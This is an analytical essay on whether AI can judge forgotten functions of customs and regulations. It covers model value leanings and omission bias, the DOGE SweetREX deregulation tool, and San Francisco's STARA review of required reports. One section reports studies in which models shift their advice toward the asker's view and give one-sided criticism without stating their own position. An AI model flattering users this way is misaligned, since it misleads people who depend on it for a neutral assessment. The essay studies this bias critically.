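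An AI can suggest functions for some customs by connecting research from separate fields. Thompson's notes on Fijian taboos and the medical papers on fish poisoning belonged to different fields, as did accounts of Andean farmers' use of the Pleiades and the research on El Niño. A model trained on both sets of work could have proposed the connection years earlier in each case. A good proposal saves researchers a great deal of time, even if they still have to do the fieldwork.

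Knowing a custom's forgotten function is also more useful to a village than advice to keep or drop the custom. If the council learned that the ceremony worked by making everyone sow together, it could move the date when the climate changed and still keep the benefit.

An AI could also compare the ceremony with customs in thousands of other societies to see whether villages with similar pests or weather have similar rules. Goodall and colleagues point out that specialists now have to extract such information by hand from hundreds of thousands of pages. The best model was already about as reliable as the human coders on one feature, whether people danced in time with each other.

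The human coders often overlooked a feature and rarely reported one that was absent, while most of the models tended to make the opposite error. False reports matter a great deal when features are rare, and in the main set of rituals a given feature was present in about 16% of cases. Suppose a model finds 60% of the real cases and wrongly reports the feature in 20% of the others. In 1,000 rituals it would report about 96 real cases and 168 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its findings would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show why someone has to check the original texts before drawing conclusions from such a comparison.

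A model can likewise suggest a function for any custom, including one that has none. Edgerton accused anthropologists of doing this, and an AI can do it much faster. It helps to ask for functions that imply different predictions. If the ceremony limits pests, families who sow early should lose more to rats. If it carries information about the weather, the elders' dates should follow the rains better than a fixed date would.

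An AI could also build a computer model of the village and remove the ceremony from it. Lansing and Kremer's model of Bali shows how useful this can be, but also that the result depends on what the modeller includes. Without serious pests, their simulated farmers had little reason to plant in large blocks. An AI that did not think to include rats would find that removing the ceremony changed nothing.

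### Proofs, forecasts and verdicts

People can rely on some AI answers without understanding how the AI reached them. If an AI writes a mathematical proof for a proof checker such as Lean, the checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the statement being proved means what they intended. But they can check the proof before anyone relies on the result, and they do not need to know whether the AI sounded confident or gave an honest account of how it found the proof.

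Nobody can check a verdict on a custom like that. The council can remove the ceremony and see what happens, or pay for a long study. Removal is a risky test. Balinese officials learned what was wrong with their plan from several years of lost harvests.

Even when a forecaster's reasons are unclear, anyone can score the forecasts once the events have happened, and AI systems now have a good record. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals scored an average of 0.26 points higher per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so accuracy depends on which AI one asks.

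In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed, arguing that questions which resolve quickly can support only limited conclusions. The company has an interest in the matter, but its point is good. A typical question might be how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Related news arrives every day, and the answer comes within months. The effects of dropping a ceremony might take ten years to appear, and no newspaper would cover them.

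The council can still ask the AI for forecasts it can soon check. The AI might say how likely it is that families who sow two weeks early next spring will lose at least 5% more of their crop to pests than their neighbours. One such forecast would reveal little. Suppose the AI says it is 90% sure that a custom is safe to drop, when customs like it are safe only 60% of the time. It would be right about any single custom more often than not. But if forty villages acted on that advice, about sixteen would run into trouble instead of the expected four, and the AI's overconfidence would be obvious.

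A quicker test might be to give an AI old customs whose functions researchers have since discovered, and count how many it calls pointless. The test is fair only if the functions were discovered after the AI's training ended and it can't look them up. Otherwise, it has probably read about the discoveries. An AI that explains the water temples of Bali perfectly may be repeating Lansing, so its answer is little evidence of how it would have advised the Indonesian government in 1970.

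### Which customs an AI is well placed to judge

An AI does best when somebody recorded the reason for a custom and people later forgot it. Levi's onion is the ideal case. If an old manual says that varnish makers used a slice of onion to judge the temperature of the oil, an AI can find the passage, quote it, and point out that the factory now has a thermometer. Anyone can check the quotation, so the AI's confidence hardly matters. Many written rules also have recorded reasons, because their drafters left minutes and reports. Even here, somebody should check that the practice has not gained a new function since.

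An AI should also do fairly well with customs whose effects are physical, quick and well studied. Food taboos and remedies often qualify, as long as the council gives the exact species and method of preparation. If a taboo concerns a little-known local plant, the AI may have to rely only on the plant's resemblance to studied ones.

An AI is poorly placed to judge customs that rest on skill, affect a whole valley at once or take a generation to show their effects, especially if nobody has studied them. The village's ceremony may fit this whole description. The AI could still use the district archives to find the years when the village sowed early and check how those harvests turned out.

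## Do current AI models lean against tradition?

An AI that has the facts about a custom may still have leanings that affect its advice. Researchers have looked for such leanings in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. When models answer everyday questions, they mostly express secular and individualist values, which might make them quick to dismiss an old ceremony. But when they have to choose whether to act, many lean toward leaving things alone, which would tend to protect the ceremony.

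### Secular answers to everyday questions

The World Values Survey has polled people in many countries for decades, and researchers often sum up its results on two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) describes it as measuring how important religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms are to people. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

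Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used these scales to compare people with AI models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They wrote 60 prompts of the kind people give chatbots, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They prepared three answers to each prompt, usually a balanced one and one from each end of a scale. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". A traditional reply would mention the support of the user's faith, and a secular one would say healing takes time.

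The researchers then surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked a favourite from the three prepared answers and one written by a Llama model. On the traditional scale, a secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and a person's score was the average of these values. In every country, scores centred on the middle but varied widely.

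Next, 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o then judged where each answer fell compared with the balanced answer. On the prepared answers, it had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered.

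The models' answers also depended on the language of the question. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. A council might therefore get a different view of its ceremony if it asked in Hindi rather than English.

The models can give traditional answers, but they rarely do so unprompted. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", although the request never mentioned tradition. Daryani and colleagues found that four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could place 40 countries close to their latest survey results. So the leaning probably comes more from which answer a model gives first than from ignorance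 of traditional values, and the council could partly correct for it by asking for several answers that represent diverse values.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models mention religion. The researchers put 150 personal and ethical questions to 27 models and gave full marks to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The models mentioned religion less than a sample of 1,125 Americans expected. They were more likely to mention it when discussing death or the meaning of life than when advising on grief, marriage or addiction. The researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatches from a pool of 343, so the gap is smaller in general than these results suggest. Still, an AI with this habit might discuss the harvest at length and never ask whether the night on the ridge helps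 people mourn or pray.

A model can express secular values without wanting to abolish anything. It might defend the ceremony for the secular reason that it brings neighbours together. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) comes closer to the council's question by having models choose between options. In one scenario, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each option. All three models came out more secular-rational than when asked about their values directly. But these were small models, with three or four billion parameters, and the holiday scenario involves a custom whose purpose people already understand.

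### A preference for doing nothing

Researchers test for omission bias by asking about the same choice twice, with the wording reversed so that not acting brings the opposite outcome. Someone with the bias prefers not to act both times. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The question is whether to give the friend permission in one version, and whether to stop him as he is about to go ahead in the other.

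Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, while someone who opposes killing it should answer no and then yes. A person who answers no both times leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other. Those answers show a preference for not intervening, whatever happens to the deer.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found stronger omission bias in models than in people. Its first study, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. When asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models were more likely than people to recommend leaving the law as it was.

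The difference was especially large on questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Cheung and colleagues found the bias in the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained as a chatbot, but not in the earlier version that had only learned to predict text. So the bias probably comes from teaching models to behave well in conversation rather than from the caution of the people whose writing they learned from.

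*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test, with 218 paired scenarios and eight models. The share of scenarios in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Within each family, the larger model did better, with the rate falling from 55% to 30% for Gemma, 49% to 11% for Llama and 27% to 17% for Qwen.

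These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They had an AI answer each one from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and kept the scenarios where the viewpoints led to opposite choices. On a random sample from all 657 scenarios, the eight models averaged 17% instead of 30%. A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act both times in 23% of scenarios, which is just as inconsistent.

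None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also tested five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18%) and Grok 4.3 (12%), but these too have successors. If the pattern within model families continues, today's best models may have less omission bias, though the researchers do not treat that pattern as a general law.

Another problem with these figures is that the inactive answer to all of Lee and colleagues' questions is "no", so a model that simply favours the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. Cheung and colleagues had found that most of the models they tested favoured "no". According to 404 Media, on dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

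*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models by independently varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull toward "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Most of this came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with its reasoning off, instead tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42, even when the options had neutral labels such as A and B.

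So if the council asks "Should we abolish the ceremony?", one model may lean toward keeping it and another toward abolishing it, and both may switch sides if the question is "Should we keep the ceremony?" An open question is safer. When Huang let models state their decisions in free text, those decisions agreed well with the models' own ratings of how acceptable each option was (median correlation 0.87). Some models also do well without open questions. For example, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting showed only small biases of every kind.

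### When abolition is the default

A model could have both secular values and omission bias, though this is only an inference, because nobody has tested the two together on customs. Such a model might describe the village's ceremony in entirely secular terms, as a relic with some social value, and still advise the council to leave it alone. Keeping the ceremony requires no action, so a model with omission bias would favor keeping it whether or not it had a function.

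That protection would disappear if the ceremony were going to end unless somebody acted. The council could put the same decision to the AI in either of these ways:

| Question to the AI | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| The ceremony continues unless the council ends it. Should the council end it? | It ends | It continues |
| The ceremony lapses this spring unless the council renews it. Should the council renew it? | It continues | It ends |

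A model that answers no to both questions would save the ceremony in one case and end it in the other, although nothing about the village had changed. Real institutions sometimes make elimination the default, as at least one US agency has done for rules under review. In such a case, omission bias and secular values could both lead the model to favour letting the ceremony lapse, and it would easily find secular reasons for doing so.

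The council can check for this by asking both questions in separate conversations. It should not ask the AI to imagine the reverse case before answering, because doing so raised the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 57% in tests by Lee and colleagues. Asking models to argue against their first answer also raised it, to 40%. Asking them to think step by step before answering cut it to 14%, but the share of scenarios in which they chose to act both times rose from 6% to 14%, so part of the improvement was a switch to the opposite inconsistency.

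Warning a model about bias doesn't reliably reduce it either. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to reduce bias in three older models. The prompts backfired for a group of judgment biases that includes favouring the status quo.

### Advice that follows the asker

The AI in the village advised abolition, whereas omission bias would predict advice to keep a custom that continues by default. It may have judged the ceremony useless. It may also have responded to a hint about what the council wanted to hear, for example if the council described the lost weeks of growing season in detail and the elders' view in half a sentence.

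Models often side with the person asking. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues, who used the ELEPHANT benchmark and found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. An elder and an impatient young farmer could each ask about the ceremony and come away believing the AI agreed with them.

Newer models differ a great deal in this respect. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas and everyday conventions, such as whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. Each model first had to pick a side on each question. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help with the same question. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured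 the side the tested model had picked.

The average of a model's two scores measures how much its own view influenced the advice, and half the difference between them measures how much the user's lean did. Suppose a model privately favours keeping a custom, and its reply scores +3 when the user also wants to keep it and −1 when the user wants to drop it. The model's influence is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the user's is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, twice as large.

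On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view harder. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Models pushed their own views hardest on moral dilemmas and least on policy, and a village custom could look like either, depending on how the council describes it. They also followed the user's lean somewhat less when the user faced a real decision than a hypothetical one, which is mildly reassuring for the council.

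When the user leaned against the side a model had picked, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and model agreed. Of the critical replies to hypothetical questions, 85% did not include the model's own view. A council that received such a reply could easily mistake a list of problems with its ceremony for a neutral assessment.

All six models argued either side at nearly full strength when asked to. The council could therefore leave its own opinion out, ask for the best case for keeping the ceremony and the best case for ending it, and compare the two. This would reduce the influence of the model's leanings, but the arguments could still be false.

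### The missing test

Apparently no one has published a test of how models judge customs whose functions are hidden from them. The studies of values and omission bias show how a model tends to talk and whether it tends to recommend action, but not its miss rate, which the council most needs to know.

Researchers could test whether models lean against tradition with a mixed set of customs. Half would have a function established by fieldwork or experiments, like the Fijian taboo on moray eel. The rest would have no function, as far as anyone can tell. The best examples of these would be customs that some communities had dropped, if researchers had followed those communities long enough afterward to notice any loss.

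Someone who did not know which customs were functional should write the descriptions, so that the wording could not hint at the answer. Each description would include what a careful visitor could observe, such as the crops, the climate and what people do, but leave out any known function. Many famous cases are in the models' training data, so the researchers would have to change the names of peoples and places, ask each model in a separate conversation whether it recognised the custom, and discard any custom that it did.

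The model would answer in free text whether the custom probably has a function, what that function might be, and what the community should do. The questions are separate because a model with omission bias could fail to identify a function and still advise keeping the custom. The researchers could then repeat the test with an asker who seems eager to abolish the custom, and again with abolition as the default. If the model missed more functions when the asker seemed eager, councils would know to leave their own opinions out when they ask for advice.

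The idle customs are there to catch models that find a function in everything. The earlier formula assumed that an AI never invents a function for an idle custom. If it does so for a share *f* of them, with *m* still the miss rate and 30% the starting chance, the chance that a custom it calls pointless is functional becomes

0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7(1 − *f*)).

Suppose a model calls 40 of 100 functional customs pointless and wrongly finds a function in 20 of 100 idle ones. If a custom has a 30% chance of having a function, the model's verdict of "pointless" would lower that chance to about 18%. Another model calls only 10 of the functional customs pointless but finds a function in 90 of the idle ones. It misses fewer functional customs, but its verdict of "pointless" would leave the chance at 30%, because it calls one custom in ten pointless whether or not the custom has a function.

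The set would have to be fairly large. If a model missed 40% of 100 functional customs, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and with only 25 customs it would be about 19. Giving the same descriptions to anthropologists and experienced farmers would also help, because the council might prefer an AI that missed 40% if the human experts it could consult missed 60%.

Even a well-run test would probably make the models look better than they are, because it could include only functions that researchers had discovered. Those are likely to be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. A model's miss rate could be considerably higher on ceremonies that no researcher has studied.

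## What has happened when governments used AI to pick rules for repeal?

Written rules, unlike the village's ceremony, usually come with a recorded reason. Before a new US federal regulation takes effect, the agency normally publishes a draft with a preamble explaining its reasons, takes public comments, and answers the main objections. If nobody at the agency can explain the rule thirty years later, its drafters have probably retired and nobody has reread the preamble.

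An AI should be well suited to this, since a forgotten preamble is much like the old manual that explains Levi's onion. But the published reason may not be the real one. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, points out that the public usually doesn't know which officials worked on a regulation or whether outside interests supplied its wording. A rule that shields one manufacturer from its competitors may have a preamble about safety. A rule can also gain a new function after its drafters have gone, as the timber in the bathroom did.

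Two American governments have tried using AI to clear out old rules, and both left a fairly detailed record. A cost-cutting team in Washington had an AI recommend which federal regulations to delete. San Francisco had an AI make a list, but people made the recommendations.

### How the federal tool worked

The team in Washington was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk championed. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* describes a presentation, dated July 1, 2025, of a plan to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool. About 100,000 would be candidates for elimination because federal law no longer required them, and agencies had until September to finish their lists. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* adds that DOGE wanted half of all regulations gone by the anniversary of President Trump's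 inauguration, so it had set a target before the agencies finished reviewing the rules. The tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks.

Much of what the public knows about the work at HUD comes from records that the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained under freedom-of-information law and describes in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The news site the Lever first reported on the slides in April 2026, in *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (Jacobin, 2026). In the slides, the tool is called SweetREX, after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, and is advertised as a solution for "regulation extermination".

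The slides and the reviewer's guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, show how the process was meant to work. For each section of a regulation, the software collected the statutes that the section cites as its authority. A language model, working from more than 8,000 words of instructions, then judged whether those statutes required the section. It put its findings in a spreadsheet with one row per section and recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each section. Policy staff marked whether they agreed, and lawyers reviewed their choices. DOGE also planned for the software to draft the repeal documents, group public comments that made similar arguments, and draft the final rule.

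DOGE told staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers who wanted to keep a rule that the tool had marked for deletion had to write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why the rule was essential, but they needed only about one sentence to delete a rule that the tool had marked to keep. If the reviewer agreed with the tool that no statute required a section, the review of that section ended. If the reviewer agreed that a statute did require it, the reviewer then looked for clauses inside it to cut.

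Three or four sentences are easy to write, and a reviewer could have a chatbot write them. The default matters most when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the tool marks 100 rules for deletion, 30 of them do something useful, and the reviewers can study only 20. Deleting the other 80 by default would remove about 24 useful rules, while keeping them would retain about 56 that do nothing. Which mistake is worse depends on the rules, since a pointless form wastes an afternoon and a missing safety standard can kill someone. A preference for inaction might protect a village ceremony, but it would not protect rules that are deleted by default.

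### "Required by law" is not the same as "useful"

Staff first had to decide whether each section was "statutorily required". Congress often gives an agency the power to make rules without specifying which ones. Suppose it lets HUD set conditions for a rent subsidy, and HUD tells landlords to have their boilers inspected every year. No statute requires the inspections, but HUD can lawfully require them, and they may save tenants from carbon monoxide poisoning. The correct answer to DOGE's question would be "no", and a reviewer who went by that answer alone would delete the rule.

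One of the slides shows a real regulation, HUD's ethics rules for its own employees, which restrict staff from owning housing projects that the department subsidises. The purpose is easy to guess. An official who owned such a project could profit from her own decisions, and the restriction guards against this whether or not Congress asked for it.

The legal question still matters because an agency can't keep a rule it had no power to make, however useful the rule is. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which may make some older rules easier to challenge. Government lawyers can reasonably look for those rules. But a rule that Congress allowed without requiring is lawful, and the spreadsheet's yes-or-no column grouped such rules with unlawful ones.

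DOGE's criteria also covered more than whether a rule was lawful. Of the nine in the guide, the first four concern whether the agency had the authority to make the rule. The next three cover rules whose costs to private parties seem to outweigh their public benefits, rules that harm innovation or economic development, and rules that burden small businesses and other private enterprises. The last two cover rules that merely repeat a statute and rules that treat people differently by race.

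The tool was supposed to consider public benefits, at least under one criterion. But the slide on what DOGE fed into the model mentions only the regulation's sections and the statutes behind them, not preambles, inspection records, accident figures or complaints from tenants. The model would have had to judge a rule's benefits from what it had learned in training, and it probably often missed the benefits of obscure rules that few people had written about. The omission of the preambles is strange, because they are public and would have been the easiest place to start.

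The criterion for rules that repeat a statute is the most convincing, because an AI can put the two passages side by side for anyone to compare. Even so, a small landlord who reads only the regulations might miss a duty that appears only in the statute after the repeal.

### Errors, and the case for the tool

TechSpot reports that one HUD employee said the tool had made several errors, including wrongly finding that the drafters of regulations had misunderstood the law. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official made the broader complaint that *Loper Bright* describes the ways Congress can delegate power too vaguely for a language model to make reasoned judgments about them. DOGE was using models from mid-2025, and current ones would probably read statutes much better. But even a model that made no legal mistakes would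 still be answering a question about legal duty, and its answer for the boiler inspection would still be "no".

Another of FedScoop's sources worried that a model would produce the answers DOGE wanted. The worry seems reasonable, because models' answers readily shift toward the views of the person asking. The instructions named deregulation as the goal, so anyone testing the tool should have checked whether its findings changed under neutral instructions.

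DOGE promoted the tool mainly as a way to save time. Its slides estimate that AI cuts the time needed to draft repeal documents from ten hours per section to half an hour, and the time needed to analyse more than 100,000 public comments from ten hours to twelve minutes. The former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted out quickly. If that is right, DOGE understated how much time AI could save and badly underestimated how much attention staff had been giving to the comments.

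DOGE also stressed that agency staff would make every decision, which was a real safeguard, at least on paper. A reviewer could reject any recommendation or exclude a section from the process, for example because it had been negotiated with the people it affects. There is also a fair argument that agencies need a push. Old rules impose costs every year, but officials are rarely blamed for leaving them alone, so a tool that makes somebody look at each rule could do a lot of good.

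The plan was weakest when the staff didn't know what a rule did. Public comments are supposed to help, since a tenant or a plumber may know things that officials don't. But DOGE wanted the same software to group and summarise the comments before staff chose which arguments belonged in the final rule. A model that had missed a rule's function once might well miss it again when a commenter explained it.

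The guide also let reviewers recommend a "direct final rule", a faster route for repeals that are unlikely to meet serious opposition. The agency publishes the repeal as final, and it takes effect unless somebody objects in time. But an official who cannot say what a rule is for will have trouble predicting who will object to its repeal.

### What the government actually repealed

No public record shows that the government repealed anywhere near 100,000 regulations on the tool's advice. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office announced that DOGE no longer existed (Sanders, 2026). HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not include the tool. A FedScoop source familiar with the released records said that neither they nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, show whether HUD rescinded any rule because of the tool.

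Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) describes a notice published that April, in which HUD said it had withdrawn documents that failed at least one of three tests. The tests were whether a statute prescribed the guidance, whether the guidance interpreted the law consistently, and whether it reduced compliance burdens. Read literally, they let HUD withdraw guidance that explained the law correctly solely because no statute prescribed it. The similarity to DOGE's spreadsheet is not evidence that an AI picked the documents. Guidance also differs from regulation because it explains duties rather than creating them.

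In May 2026, HUD and the Department of Agriculture dropped a 2024 decision that had raised energy-efficiency standards for new homes with federally backed financing. According to the Sabin Center's *HUD, Department of Agriculture Rescind Energy Efficiency Standards for New Construction*, the agencies wanted to increase the supply of housing and make it cheaper. People can argue with that choice, but it has little to do with Chesterton's fence, because the officials knew what the rule was for and decided that it cost too much.

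The best evidence that an agency has acted on AI advice comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward, which opposes the administration's policies, says the department released records confirming that it used AI in repealing guidance documents. The effect of these repeals on veterans is unknown.

### Reasons that would satisfy a court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, repealing a regulation counts as rulemaking, so the agency generally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. American law therefore already applies something like Chesterton's fence to regulations, with the burden of proof on the agency that wants to remove one. DOGE's instructions shifted that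 burden within the agency to anyone who wanted to keep a rule, but the agency would still have to justify a repeal if it were challenged in court.

AI makes such explanations harder in one respect. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report in which Hans van Oostrom, director of an AI centre at the University of Florida, says that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. An agency doesn't need to understand the model if its staff check the rule and reach their own reasons, but it will struggle to justify the repeal if its only reason is that the tool marked the rule for deletion.

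In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that agencies may have to tell a court how they designed and prompted an AI tool and how staff checked its answers. She adds that checking an AI's work properly, including looking for what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts do the job from the start. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking, and this second claim seems too strong, since checking that two passages of law mean the same thing takes minutes. Her claim is more plausible for a rule whose function nobody has looked into, because the checker would have to do the research that the AI skipped.

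DOGE told agencies the opposite, promising that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect them in court. The tool might instead protect them because challengers can't easily tell that it was used. Dooling notes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed. Courts also presume that officials followed proper procedure unless somebody shows otherwise. A tenants' group could therefore have a strong legal argument against a repeal and never learn of it, because the group wouldn't know that AI had chosen the rule.

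The closest ruling so far concerned grants rather than rules. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon blocked roughly $100 million in cuts to humanities funding. DOGE had used ChatGPT in choosing which grants to end. CBS News reports that she found the cuts violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE officials had no authority to make them. The cuts would have been just as unlawful if a person had chosen the grants without AI. But the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the judge also criticised the government for blaming the AI for its recommendations, so officials shouldn't expect that excuse to work.

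### When an AI writes the reasons too

Agencies have also started using AI to write new rules, which could make those rules harder for later reformers to judge. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough." The argument for using Gemini was that it could produce in minutes a draft that takes staff months. Dooling told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of skepticism.

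One attendee at a staff demonstration recalled the presenter describing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", which Gemini could produce as well as anyone. There is probably some truth in this, but the preamble is also where a reformer in 2056 will look to find out what the rule was for. She loses nothing if staff worked out their reasons first and had Gemini write them up, but if Gemini made up the reasons from a few keywords, she will read a fluent account of a purpose nobody had and be unable to tell it from a real one.

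The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. This applies to keeping rules as well as dropping them. An agency that wants to protect a regulation can now produce a polished defence of it in a minute, so such a defence is weaker evidence that the regulation is worth keeping.

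### San Francisco's list of reports

San Francisco used AI for a much simpler task, finding the reports that city laws require departments to write. There were about 177 such requirements in 2000 and more than twice as many in 2025. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) explains that they were scattered through nearly 16 million words of codes and resolutions. Stanford University's RegLab had built the Statutory Analysis Research Assistant (STARA), which uses language models to search laws systematically. The city had already used it to help list its commissions.

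STARA found 528 required reports. Forty were excluded, for example because voters had approved them or because the city was already revising them. The City Attorney's Office went through the other 488 with the departments and looked for reports that nobody wrote any more, that could be merged into others, or that no longer served a useful purpose. In June 2025 the City Attorney, David Chiu, proposed deleting 140, changing 34 and leaving the other 314 alone. The 174 proposed deletions and changes covered 36% of the reports the city could amend.

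Some of the deletions are hard to dispute. One law required the Director of Public Works to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. A rule more than eighty years old required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which already had newer reporting duties. In both cases, people could see without relying on an AI that the reason for the rule had gone.

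Departments had already stopped writing some of the reports, so the city had, in effect, tried doing without them. If nobody had missed a report in ten years, that is better evidence that the city could drop it than any AI's opinion. The evidence isn't perfect, because the people who would have used the report may never have known that the law entitled them to it.

This way of working also meant that the AI's mistakes did fairly little harm. If STARA overlooked a report, the requirement stayed in force. If it listed something that wasn't a report, the department would probably notice. At HUD, by contrast, a false "not required" would lead to a rule's deletion unless somebody stepped in.

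### The vote and the surveillance audit

The project produced a 362-page ordinance. According to Mission Local, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, was due to vote on June 30, 2026. Several supervisors said the ordinance was so broad that they couldn't understand all the changes. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, who seldom comments on legislation, called it a "deviation from the norm". The board's president, Rafael Mandelman, postponed the vote for two weeks.

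During those two weeks, amendments restored several reports. The police and the district attorney would keep giving domestic violence data to the Department on the Status of Women. The amendments also kept reports on sexual harassment and updates on how many small businesses the city's case managers had helped.

The restored reports suggest a weakness in asking departments which reports are useless. A department knows how many hours it spends writing a report, but it may not know how other people use it. A police analyst who compiles domestic violence figures, for example, may never hear what anybody does with them. Asking the writers is still much better than asking nobody, but the city should also have asked the readers. The public debate partly made up for not asking them.

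The ordinance's one remaining disputed change cut the city's audit of its surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder said the frequency was crucial to civil liberties, and Supervisor Shamann Walton said the reporting requirements were "in place for a reason". Everyone seems to have understood what the audit was for, but they disagreed about how often the city needed it. An AI that found the requirement in the code could not settle that disagreement.

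Suppose a department starts misusing a camera system on a random day, and the next audit catches it. With yearly audits, the misuse lasts six months on average and a year at most. With audits every five years, it lasts two and a half years on average and five at most. The city skips four of every five audits, and whether that is a good trade depends on how often misuse happens and how else people might discover it.

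On July 14, the board passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4. Supervisor Myrna Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted against it. She objected to combining so many in one ordinance, and said that dropping reports involved policy decisions. A different AI had helped the city find what to repeal, and the resulting ordinance changed so much that Melgar needed Anthropic's Claude to follow it.

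Her objection to the bundle has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose each of the 174 changes in the original proposal had only a 1% chance of being a harmful mistake, independently of the others. The chance that the package contained at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁷⁴ ≈ 83%.

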